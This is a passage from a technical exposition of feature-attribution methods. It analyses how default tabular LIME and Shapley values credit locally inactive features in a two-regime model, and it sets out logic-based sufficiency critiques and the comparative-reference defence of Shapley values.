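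*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients that this default version approaches as the number of artificial inputs grows. Garreau and von Luxburg change the public implementation only slightly. They assume that all features are continuous, switch off automatic feature selection, and drop the ridge penalty from the theory, though they keep it in most of their experiments.

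### What default LIME does to a table

LIME first divides the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. In the two-regime model, every feature is uniform on $[-1,1]$, so the bin edges are $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$.

To make an artificial input, LIME picks one of the four bins for each feature with equal probability, independently of the other features. It then draws a value from a Gaussian fitted to the training data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. By default, it makes 5,000 artificial inputs.

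For each artificial input, LIME records an indicator $z_j$ that equals one if feature $j$ falls in the same bin as the value being explained, and zero otherwise. The regression uses these indicators instead of the drawn values. Each coefficient therefore describes the influence of a range, such as "$X_3$ between 0.5 and 1", which is easier to read than a slope.

The indicators also determine the weight of each artificial input:

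$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{number of features in a different bin}}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The weight does not depend on the numerical distance between values. If $x_3=0.51$, an artificial value of 0.49 counts as different, while 0.99 counts as the same. A value of −0.9 also counts as different, but it lowers the weight no more than 0.49 does.

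LIME's public code sets $\nu=0.75\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With six features, $\nu$ is 1.84, the value used in the calculations below. Published papers give different formulas. Garreau and von Luxburg give $\sqrt{0.75d}$ (2.12 with six features), their earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) gives $0.75d$ (4.5), and *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) gives a constant 0.75.

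Finally, LIME fits a linear model in the indicators by ridge regression, which minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with $\lambda=1$. With thousands of artificial inputs and a wide bandwidth, the weighted sum of squared errors is much larger than the penalty.

### The coefficients in large samples

For $p$ bins per feature, let $c=\frac1p+\bigl(1-\frac1p\bigr)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, which is the average factor that one feature contributes to the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, without the penalty, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

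$$\beta_j=c^{-d}\left\{\frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi f]+\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi z_jf]\right\}.$$

The expectations run over LIME's artificial inputs, not over the data. A simpler form of the same expression follows from the way the weights are built. A sum in an exponent becomes a product, so $\pi$ is a product of one factor per feature. LIME also draws the bins independently, and reweighting independent draws by such a product leaves them independent. The indicators are then uncorrelated under the weights, and with uncorrelated predictors least squares treats each one as if it were alone in the regression. The coefficient of a lone yes-or-no predictor is a difference between two averages:

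$$\beta_j=\mathbb E_\pi[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E_\pi[f\mid z_j=0].$$

Here $\mathbb E_\pi$ is the weighted mean. So LIME compares the model's average output when feature $j$ is in the input's bin with its average output when feature $j$ is in some other bin, while every other feature varies over its whole range.

The theorem's guarantee is extremely loose. For the two-regime model, it requires about $4\times10^{19}$ artificial inputs to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The limit is still reliable. In the paper's experiments with linear models and Gaussian kernels, the results of 100 runs with the default 5,000 inputs were close to the predicted values.

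Two inputs that share all their bins get the same coefficients, apart from sampling noise, because the formula depends on the input only through its bins. The model's output usually varies within a bin, so the LIME surrogate can't match it everywhere, and LIME, unlike Shapley values, doesn't satisfy efficiency.

For a linear model with coefficient $\lambda_j$, the result is $\lambda_j$ times the difference between the mean of $x_j$ in the input's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. With the default bins, LIME's coefficient is therefore more like the Shapley value $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[X_i])$ than a slope. In one experiment with ten features uniform on $[-10,10]$, Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five for a central input. This put the input in the middle bin of every feature, where the two averages are nearly equal, so all ten coefficients dropped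 to nearly zero although the linear model hadn't changed. They regard this as a defect because changing the bins should not erase features that matter.

### Why a never-used feature gets zero

By their Proposition 9, if a bounded model $f$ doesn't depend on feature $j$ anywhere, then $\beta_j=0$ for any bandwidth.

Written as a difference of averages, the formula gives feature $j$ a coefficient of zero when $f$ ignores that feature. The bin of feature $j$ is independent of the other features under the weights, and $f$ depends only on those others, so the average output is the same whether or not feature $j$ is in the input's bin. The penalty only pulls coefficients towards zero, so it can't make this one nonzero. With a finite sample, the coefficient can still differ from zero because of sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg checked the result on a wine-quality dataset with a kernel model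 that ignored the last six features, and LIME's coefficients for those six scattered around zero.

The result holds even when features are strongly correlated in the training set, because LIME draws each feature's bin independently when it generates artificial inputs. A feature the model doesn't use therefore gets zero credit even if it duplicates one the model does use. Like the marginal value function, LIME ignores the correlation and queries the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

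The argument holds only if the feature has no effect on $f$ anywhere that LIME samples. This is true of $X_5$, but $X_3$ affects $f$ at every artificial input with a positive $X_6$.

### The calculation for the two-regime model

Applying the large-sample formula to the two-regime model takes only a few lines, though neither Garreau and von Luxburg nor Amoukou and Brunel do so. The input is the same as before, $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.4,\ -0.3)$.

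With $\nu=0.75\sqrt6$, a feature in a different bin multiplies the weight by $w=e^{-1/6.75}\approx0.862$. The input's own bin for $X_6$ runs from −0.5 to 0. Of the other three, two lie in the positive regime, so the share of the weight with $X_6>0$ is

$$r=\frac{2w}{1+3w}\approx0.48.$$

LIME takes 48% of its evidence from a regime that doesn't apply to the input it is meant to explain. Without any weights, the share would be 50%.

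$X_3$ affects the output only in that regime. Its mean is 0.75 in its own bin and −0.25 on average across the other three, a gap of 1, so its coefficient is $r\times1\approx0.48$. $X_1$ matters only in the regime that applies. Its gap is $0.25-(-0.083)=0.333$, so its coefficient is $0.52\times0.333\approx0.17$. $X_4$ has the same coefficient as $X_3$, and $X_2$ the same as $X_1$. Both inactive features therefore outrank both active ones, as they did with the exact Shapley values at this input.

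Some of that ranking comes from the input, whose inactive features happen to have large values, but the share $r$ doesn't depend on this. If a feature has slope $a$ in the input's own regime and $a'$ in the other, LIME's coefficient is $(1-r)a+ra'$, multiplied by the gap between bins. Shapley values combine the two slopes in the same way, but in this model the weight on $a'$ is only 0.25, compared with 0.48 for default LIME.

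When the switch is negative, $X_3$ outranks $X_1$ at one in four inputs. It does so when $x_3$ lies in one of the two outer bins and $x_1$ in one of the two inner ones. Leaving the switch aside, at least one inactive feature outranks at least one active feature at 9 in 16 inputs (56%). For Shapley values the figure was 39%.

The bins also make LIME's coefficients jump. Lowering $x_3$ from 0.51 to 0.49 does not change the output, but the LIME coefficient of $x_3$ falls from 0.48 to 0.16.

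LIME does worst on the switch, $X_6$, the one feature that decides which rule applies. Its coefficient is about −0.03, and with 5,000 artificial inputs the standard error is between 0.02 and 0.03, so a single run of default LIME can't reliably tell $X_6$ from $X_5$, which is never used. As the bandwidth grows, LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ tends to $p/(p-1)$ times the change in the average output when feature $j$ is held in its own bin, which is essentially the feature's main effect in the functional decomposition. $X_3$ has a main effect of $x_3/2$, and LIME reports it without the interaction that cancels it at this input. $X_6$ has interactions but no main effect, so its coefficient is almost zero.

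LIME's surrogate fits the model poorly here. It predicts about 0.96 at an input where the model returns 0.3, and it accounts for only 16% of the weighted variance in the outputs. A user who noticed this would have reason to doubt the whole explanation, but couldn't tell from the poor fit that $X_3$ and $X_4$ are the features to distrust.

None of the four published bandwidths fixes the problem. The coefficient of $X_3$ stays between 0.37 and 0.50, and that of $X_1$ between 0.17 and 0.21. Adding features makes the problem slightly worse, because the default bandwidth grows with $\sqrt d$ and a mismatched bin then lowers a sample's weight by less. Padding the model with unused features to a total of 100 raises the share of weight in the wrong regime from 48.1% to 49.9%.

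### Narrowing the bandwidth

In the large-sample formula, a smaller $\nu$ fixes the problem. As $\nu$ shrinks, the weight concentrates on artificial inputs that share the original's bins, and $r$ tends to zero. The table gives the coefficients before the ridge penalty, along with two measures of the drawbacks of a smaller $\nu$. The first is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted inputs that would carry as much information. The second is the approximate share of each coefficient that remains after the penalty, assuming the penalty does not apply to the intercept.

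| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Weight where $X_6>0$ | $X_1$ (active) | $X_3$ (inactive) | $X_6$ (switch) | Effective sample, out of 5,000 | Share left by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 (default) | 48% | 0.17 | 0.48 | −0.03 | 4,870 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.09 | 3,560 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.41 | 53 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.33 | 0.01 | −0.66 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

$X_1$ overtakes $X_3$ once $\nu$ falls below about 0.56, but by then few inputs carry any weight. At $\nu=0.5$ the standard errors are on the order of 0.1, so a single run could easily rank a coefficient of 0.19 above one of 0.27. At $\nu=0.3$ the coefficients have almost the right pattern, but LIME would have to estimate them from the equivalent of one or two artificial inputs, and the penalty then removes nearly everything.

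With four bins per feature, only one artificial input in $4^6=4096$ shares all six bins with the original. For a model this small, one could draw a few hundred thousand inputs to find matches, but with 20 features only about one input in a trillion would match.

With no penalty and a bandwidth approaching zero, each coefficient compares the input's own cell with cells that differ from it in only one feature. This is a binned form of leave-one-out, or occlusion, which *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes as comparing the prediction given all features with the prediction when one is missing. The paper notes that LIME reproduces leave-one-out exactly under a particular choice of weights, but that the exponential weights used in practice are harder to analyse.

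As the bandwidth shrinks, the total weight of the sample eventually becomes too small to offset the penalty, which then pushes every coefficient to zero. This explains the zeros in Garreau and von Luxburg's plots, since their experiments keep the penalty. They write that every coefficient tends to zero with the bandwidth, but their formula without the penalty doesn't imply this. As they point out, it gives a linear model coefficients that don't depend on the bandwidth, and here the coefficient of $X_1$ tends to 1/3. Gaudel et al. got the same result as the plots with a random forest on the UCI wine data, where LIME returned zero for every feature at a bandwidth of 0.1. That dataset has 13 features, so with four bins each, an artificial input matches the explained input on all of them about once in 67 million draws.

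Garreau and von Luxburg call this the paradox of small bandwidth, because the setting that should make an explanation most local leaves no explanation. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 also reordered the features. They recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. That advice is sensible for getting repeatable explanations, but it also keeps $r$ close to one half.

At bandwidths between the extremes, a coefficient can change sign. In their plots for a kernel model of wine quality, one feature has a negative influence at some bandwidths and a positive one at others. The variant of the two-regime model from the Shapley discussion, where the output is $X_1$ when $X_6\le0$ and $-3X_1$ otherwise, shows how this happens. If the input's $X_6$ is negative, LIME's blended slope is $(1-r)-3r=1-4r$. With the same six features and the default bandwidth, this is −0.92, although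 the slope that applies is +1. LIME therefore gives $X_1$ credit with the wrong sign, whereas Shapley values gave it no credit in this model. The blended slope reaches zero near $\nu=0.56$ and is positive only below that.

Garreau and von Luxburg found a worse version of the problem, in which some bandwidths cancel the coefficient of a feature in a linear model. Their analysis used true Euclidean distance from the input and one Gaussian for all bins. This cancellation can't happen under LIME's default weights.

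LIME's explanations can't be more local than its bins, whatever the bandwidth. If the switch flipped at $X_6=0.98$ instead of 0, $X_3+X_4$ would apply to only 1% of inputs. Those inputs would fall in the bin for $X_6$ that runs from 0.5 to 1, where only about 1.5% of the artificial values exceed 0.98. Even with all the weight inside that bin, an explanation of one of them would almost entirely describe the rule for the other 99% of inputs. Shapley values at least divided their weight about equally between the two rules. Thinner bins would help, but would leave fewer artificial inputs in each cell.

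These faults come more from LIME's default settings than from local linear fitting in general. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without the bins gives explanations close to those of gradient-based methods. The gradient with respect to a locally inactive feature is zero.

### Trees and kernel models

The same mechanism affects models used in practice, such as decision trees. A decision tree returns a constant on each of its boxes, and LIME is linear in the model, so the explanation of a tree is the sum of the explanations of its boxes. For example, if a model with two features returns 1 in a single cell of LIME's grid and 0 everywhere else, LIME gives both features a coefficient of 0.34 at an input inside that cell, using the default bandwidth for two features.

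When the input moves along the second axis to another row of the grid, but stays in the same column as the raised cell, the model returns 0 there and all around it. LIME still gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.22, 64% of its coefficient at the raised cell, and the second feature −0.11. These coefficients are the same whether the input is one row away or three, because the weights depend on how many bins differ, regardless of how far apart they are.

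Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a tree trained on a bump function. LIME still gave the first coordinate a large coefficient at two inputs that were far from the bump but lined up with it along one axis. Gaussian kernel models, which are smooth, produce the same artefact wherever the input shares a bin with the centre of a kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg think a feature should get zero where the function is completely flat around the input, which is close to the local reading of the no-credit criterion. They make an exception for the bin that contains the raised box.

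They also give reasons to think the artefact is less serious in practice. Such alignments become rarer as the number of features grows, and they suspect that real local variation outweighs the artefact in complicated models. Weights based on actual distance might reduce it further. The point about alignment doesn't apply to the two-regime model, where the other regime fills half of the input space however many features there are.

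### The LIME evidence in Amoukou and Brunel

Amoukou and Brunel prove a theorem about Shapley values but none about LIME. They note that, outside linear and additive models, little work explains what either method computes. They list known weaknesses, such as the choice of kernel width and variation between runs. They claim that LIME, like Shapley values, does poorly at identifying the locally important features of the two-regime model. They support this claim with an appendix and scored tests.

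The listed weaknesses don't establish that claim. Changes in LIME's scores with the kernel width or between runs show that the scores depend on a setting or on chance, but not which features should have scored zero. A non-zero score also proves little by itself. A feature such as $X_5$, whose coefficient is zero in both regimes, is never used, so any credit that default LIME gives it is sampling noise, which more artificial inputs would remove. A fair test needs a feature such as $X_3$, whose coefficient is zero in the input's regime and non-zero in the other. The large-sample formula establishes that the claim is correct for such a feature.

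## The logical view: features that no sufficient reason needs

Local inactivity is an awkward standard because it leaves almost nothing to credit in decision trees and needs an exemption for the switch in the two-regime model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, take a standard from logic that avoids both problems. They consider the minimal sets of feature values that are enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and call a feature irrelevant if it appears in none of these sets. They argue that a sound score should be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for the rest.

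### Minimal sufficient sets

A set $S$ of features is sufficient at an input $x$ if every input $z$ that shares its values on $S$ gets the same prediction:

$$z_S=x_S\;\Rightarrow\;f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }z.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it makes it insufficient. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. It can be written as a rule, such as "if income is below 20,000 and the applicant has defaulted before, refuse the loan". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the definition to numerical outputs by treating two outputs as the same when they differ by at most a chosen tolerance $\delta$.

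A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values one could change, holding the rest fixed, to change the prediction. Every minimal sufficient set overlaps with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise one could change the prediction while holding a sufficient set fixed. A fuller version of this duality shows that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

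At the worked input of the two-regime model, $\{X_1,X_2,X_6\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set when the tolerance is zero, so $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant and the switch $X_6$ is relevant without needing an exemption. The definition also works for decision trees. If a model's output varies at all, the empty set is not sufficient, so at least one feature is relevant at every input.

### One function at two inputs

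The function "$X_1$ or $X_2$" returns 1 if at least one of two yes-or-no features is 1. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 half the time.

| Features fixed | Expected output at (1, 0) | Sufficient? | Expected output at (1, 1) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| $X_1$ | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| $X_2$ | 1/2 | no | 1 | yes |
| both | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |

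At $(1,0)$ the only minimal sufficient set is $\{X_1\}$, so $X_2$ is irrelevant. The exact Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\,(1-1)=-\tfrac18.$$

$X_2$ gets $-1/8$ because fixing it at 0 before fixing $X_1$ lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. As in the two-regime model, the credit comes from a comparison in which the feature that determines the output is not fixed.

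At $(1,1)$, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both features are inactive. They are still relevant, because either one is enough to guarantee the output. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/8, which the logical criterion allows. A rule that gave inactive features zero would leave the gap of 1/4 between the prediction and the average unexplained.

Logical irrelevance therefore differs from local inactivity. An irrelevant feature can't change the prediction alone, however far it moves, because a feature that could would be a contrastive explanation by itself, and so relevant. But a locally inactive feature can still be relevant if it matters only in combination with others, as at $(1,1)$, or only when it moves a long way, as $X_6$ does.

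$X_3$ can also be both inactive and relevant in the two-regime model. When $x_3+x_4$ equals $x_1+x_2$, fixing those four features determines the output whatever the switch's position, so $X_3$ belongs to a minimal sufficient set. With a tolerance of 0.1, this happens at about 1 input in 15. At the other inputs, the logical and local criteria both require $X_3$ to get zero credit.

### Five types of failure

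In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define five ways in which exact Shapley values can conflict with relevance, and prove that each occurs in arbitrarily large models with yes-or-no features and outputs. The percentages come from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, in which they checked all 65,536 such functions of four features. A function counts toward a percentage if the failure occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs.

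| Type | What goes wrong at one input | Number of features covered by the proof | Share of four-feature functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | any, from 3 | 99.67% |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | any, from 4 | 61.72% |
| I3 | A relevant feature has a score of zero | odd, from 3 | 11.90% |
| I4 | A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | even, from 4 | 3.96% |
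| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | any, from 4 | not counted |

One of their functions shows I4. It has four features:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1\text{ and }x_2 & \text{if } x_3=0,\\ x_1 & \text{if } x_3=1,\ x_4=0,\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3=1,\ x_4=1.\end{cases}$$

At $(0,0,1,1)$ the output is 0. The minimal sufficient sets are $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_2,X_4\}$, so only $X_3$ is irrelevant. The scores are:

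| Feature | Value | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | yes | −0.125 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | yes | −0.333 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | no | 0.083 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | yes | 0 |

$X_3$ gets credit because the model returns 1 for half of all inputs when $X_3$ is 1 and for only a quarter when it is 0. Fixing it at 1 therefore raises the expected output from 3/8 to 1/2. $X_4$ determines whether the model copies $X_1$ or $X_2$, which are both 0 here. If only $X_1$ is already fixed, fixing $X_4$ makes the model copy the unknown $X_2$ rather than the known 0, so the expected output rises. If only $X_2$ is already fixed, fixing $X_4$ lowers the expected output by the same amount. The two effects cancel, even though $X_4$ and $X_2$ together guarantee the output.

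### What the proofs and counts establish

The proof for I1 combines two different yes-or-no functions, $g$ and $h$. Neither is constant, and $h$ returns 1 whenever $g$ does. A new feature switches between them, selecting $g$ when it is 0 and $h$ when it is 1. The proof then uses an input where the new feature is 1 and both functions return 0.

Suppose a sufficient set contains the switch. Then $h$ and $g$ both return 0 at every input that agrees with the rest of the set. The set is still sufficient without the switch, so the switch is irrelevant. But fixing it at 1 changes the expected output by half the difference between the averages of $h$ and $g$. That difference is never negative, and it is positive when no other feature is fixed, so the irrelevant switch gets a positive Shapley value.

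These are existence proofs. Huang and Marques-Silva also give lower bounds, which they call loose, on how many functions show some of the failures. For I4 with $n$ features, the bound is $2^{2^{(n-2)/2}}-2$. That is 2 functions when $n=4$, where the enumeration found 2,592. When $n=10$, it is 65,534 out of $2^{1024}$ possible functions. The bound grows with $n$ but shrinks towards zero as a share of all functions, so the proofs don't establish that the failures are common in large models.

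The percentages in the enumeration are also percentages of functions, not inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva counted 105,184 cases of I2 and 5,728 of I4 across the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, so at most about 10% of combinations can show I2 and at most 0.55% can show I4. Most Boolean functions also don't resemble anything a person would train.

They therefore also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features. No relevant feature scored zero in these trees, but an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset. In three of the six datasets, this happened at more than half of the inputs. This is better evidence that misranking matters in practice, although these trees have at most ten features.

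With numerical outputs, a relevant feature can get a score of zero while an irrelevant one gets credit. Létoffé and colleagues use a small regression tree that returns 1 whenever $X_1=1$. When $X_1=0$, it returns $-1/2$ if $X_2=0$ and $3/2$ if $X_2=1$. At $(1,1)$, fixing $X_1$ is enough to determine the output, yet $X_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0 and $X_2$ gets 1/4. They set the tolerance at 0.5, which by their own definition makes outputs of 1 and 3/2 count as the same, so $\{X_2\}$ would also be sufficient and $X_2$ would be relevant. With any smaller tolerance, $X_2$ is irrelevant, as they report.

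The inversion also occurs in models whose output has no jumps. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, as its title suggests, concerns models whose output can change only at a limited rate. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) summarise one such model, where the feature that determines the output again scores zero and the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

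### Keeping Shapley values and changing the value function

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) blames the failures on groups of features that shouldn't count when one explains a prediction, which is close to Amoukou and Brunel's complaint about averaging over every group. Létoffé and colleagues chose a different repair in 2024. They keep every group and the Shapley formula, and replace the expected output with a payoff based on whether the prediction stays the same. Their two main versions are

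$$v_s(S)=P\bigl(f(X)=f(x)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr),\qquad v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_s(S)=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $v_s$, the payoff is the probability that the prediction stays the same, so the scores don't depend on the numerical values of the other outputs. By contrast, changing the output $-1/2$ to $-5/2$ in the regression tree raises the ordinary score of $X_1$ from 0 to 1/4, though the tree still returns 1 whenever $X_1=1$.

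But $v_s$ doesn't guarantee that irrelevant features score zero. When a yes-or-no model returns 1, its expected output equals the probability that it returns 1, so $v_s$ leaves the scores unchanged. In the "or" example, $X_2$ still gets $-1/8$ at $(1,0)$. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP software with this payoff on six decision trees that two of them had already used to show failures. The number of inputs at which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one fell from 43 of 112 to 0.

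The function $v_a$ assigns 1 to a group of features if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient group into a sufficient one, so all its contributions are zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, when it completes a minimal sufficient set. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient group insufficient, so no negative contribution can cancel that positive one. Assigning 1 instead to groups that could change the prediction if their features were allowed to vary yields the same scores.

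Applied to the examples so far, $v_a$ gives these scores, in order of feature number:

| Model and input | Payoff: expected output | Payoff: sufficiency ($v_a$) |
|---|---|---|
| "$X_1$ or $X_2$" at (1, 0) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| "$X_1$ or $X_2$" at (1, 1) | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Four-feature function at (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1/8, −1/3, 1/12, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 0, 1/6 |
| Two-regime model, worked input | 0.15, 0.075, 0.225, 0.2, 0, −0.35 | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3 |

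The new scores are zero where the logical criterion requires it, but they carry less information. They always add up to 1, rather than to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and they are never negative. In the two-regime model, a user can no longer see that $X_1$ contributed twice as much to the output as $X_2$, or whether either feature raised or lowered it.

Scores based on $v_a$ can also be harder to compute than SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of Boolean circuits on which exact SHAP scores take polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued in 2023 that any score that respects relevance would probably be hard to compute.

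Their software, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores. For complex models it tests sufficiency only on a sample, so a set counts as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. Létoffé and colleagues allow the sample to be the training data, but the test can then give wrong results when features are continuous. If no other training row has the same value of $X_5$ as the input, no row can contradict $\{X_5\}$, so it counts as sufficient even though the model never uses $X_5$. In the two-regime model all six features would then score 1/6. Grouping values into ranges or using a sample that reuses the input's own values would reduce the problem.

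In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues ran experiments on eleven datasets, giving nuSHAP and SHAP the same samples. They measured agreement between the two methods' top-five rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.41 on a spam dataset and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the other datasets. However, two scores with different payoffs can be expected to disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show which one a user should prefer.

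### Whether sufficiency is the right test

Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that some attribution methods aim to rank features by importance instead of selecting a sufficient set. They reply with a promise quoted from the early literature, that Shapley values give zero to a feature with no influence on the prediction. That promise paraphrases the null-player axiom, and $X_3$ in the four-feature function isn't a null player, so its score doesn't break the axiom. The results do refute a looser reading of "influence", on which a non-zero score shows that a feature helps to secure this prediction. They don't settle whether Shapley values have a different, legitimate use.

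Sufficiency is also a poor guide to importance when exceptions are rare. Suppose $X_1$ is 0 or 1, and $X_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A model returns 0 if $X_2$ exceeds 0.999 and $X_1$ otherwise. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=0.5$, neither feature is sufficient alone, because $X_2$ could exceed 0.999 if only $X_1$ were fixed, and $X_1$ could be 0 if only $X_2$ were fixed. So $v_a$ gives each feature 1/2, while the ordinary Shapley values are about 0.49975 and 0.00075. Equal scores would mislead a user who wants to know what mainly drives the output, although a user who wants a guarantee does need to know about $X_2$.

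Linear models show the same weakness. If every coefficient is non-zero and the tolerance is zero, freeing any feature lets the output change, so only the full set is sufficient. Every feature then gets the same score, whether its coefficient is 100 or 0.01. A larger tolerance would separate them, but someone has to choose it, and a feature's score can jump when the tolerance crosses a threshold.

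The choice of minimal sets is also open to question. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) notes that logic-based abduction allows other definitions, such as accepting only the sets with the fewest features. For the function "$X_1$, or both $X_2$ and $X_3$" at $(1,1,1)$, the minimal sufficient sets are $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2,X_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. If only the smallest set counted, $X_2$ and $X_3$ would be irrelevant, even though the model would be the same.

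Some replies concern SHAP's record more than its logic. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence based on SHAP's demonstrated effectiveness, its part in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. They answer correctly that popularity can't establish rigour, but SHAP's record could still show that its scores are useful for something other than finding sufficient sets. The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend that readers consult the public reviews.

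Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva have themselves since conceded part of the objection. They write in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) that scores built on $v_a$ neglect the contribution of insufficient sets, which can also carry important information. Under $v_a$, a set that rules out nearly every way of changing the prediction gets the same payoff as one that rules out none. Their new scores also count insufficient sets, and measure how effectively each feature excludes adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the prediction.

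## The defence: Shapley values answer a comparative question

The objections so far assume that a local attribution should describe how the model treats one input. A defender of Shapley values can reject that assumption. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the reference distribution, so they explain why this case came out differently from others. A feature with no effect at the input can still help explain the difference if it has an effect at the reference cases.

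Merrick and Taly (2019) develop this reading in *The Explanation Game*. They draw on psychology research according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. In their example, grading software gives a student's work a B+. The useful comparison is with the work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the work submitted.

### One reference at a time

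Merrick and Taly start with a comparison between the input $x$ and a single reference input $r$. Features in the group $S$ take their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $r$:

$$v_{x,r}(S)=f(x_S,r_{\bar S})-f(r).$$

The Shapley values of this game add up to $f(x)-f(r)$. Merrick and Taly then prove that, under the marginal value function, the scores for a whole reference distribution are the average of these single-reference scores:

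$$\phi_i=\mathbb E_{R}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{x,R})\bigr].$$

The proof needs only the linearity axiom. It doesn't cover the conditional value function in general, because that function's distribution of references changes with $S$. It does cover it when the features are independent, because the two value functions then agree.

In the two-regime model, this result shows which references give $X_3$ its credit. Take an input with $x_6<0$. If the reference has $r_6\le0$, every mixture of the two stays in the regime $X_1+X_2$, so replacing $r_3$ with $x_3$ never changes the output and $X_3$ gets zero credit. If the reference has $r_6>0$, the mixture stays in the regime $X_3+X_4$ until $x_6$ replaces $r_6$. In half of the orderings, $x_3$ replaces $r_3$ before that and changes the output by $x_3-r_3$. In the other half it has no effect, so the score of $X_3$ is $(x_3-r_3)/2$.

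The average of $r_3$ is zero and half of the references have $r_6>0$, which gives the familiar $x_3/4$. All of it comes from references in the other regime. At the worked input, where the output is 0.3, the average scores against each group of references are:

| References | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | $X_6$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_6\le 0$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
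| $r_6>0$ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.3 |

When the references come from the input's own regime, Shapley values give exactly the explanation that Amoukou and Brunel want. $X_5$, which the model never uses, gets zero credit against every reference, as the null-player axiom requires.

### Why an inactive feature can belong in a comparison

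Suppose the reference is $(0,\ 0,\ -0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0.6)$, whose output is −0.3. The worked input's output is 0.6 higher. The Shapley values divide this difference by assigning 0.7 to $X_3$, 0.3 to $X_4$, 0.1 to $X_1$, 0.05 to $X_2$ and −0.55 to the switch. The reference's output is low partly because its $X_3$ is low. If its $X_3$ were 0.9, as in the worked input, its output would be 1.1. Someone who asks why the two outputs differ therefore has good reason to want to know about $X_3$.

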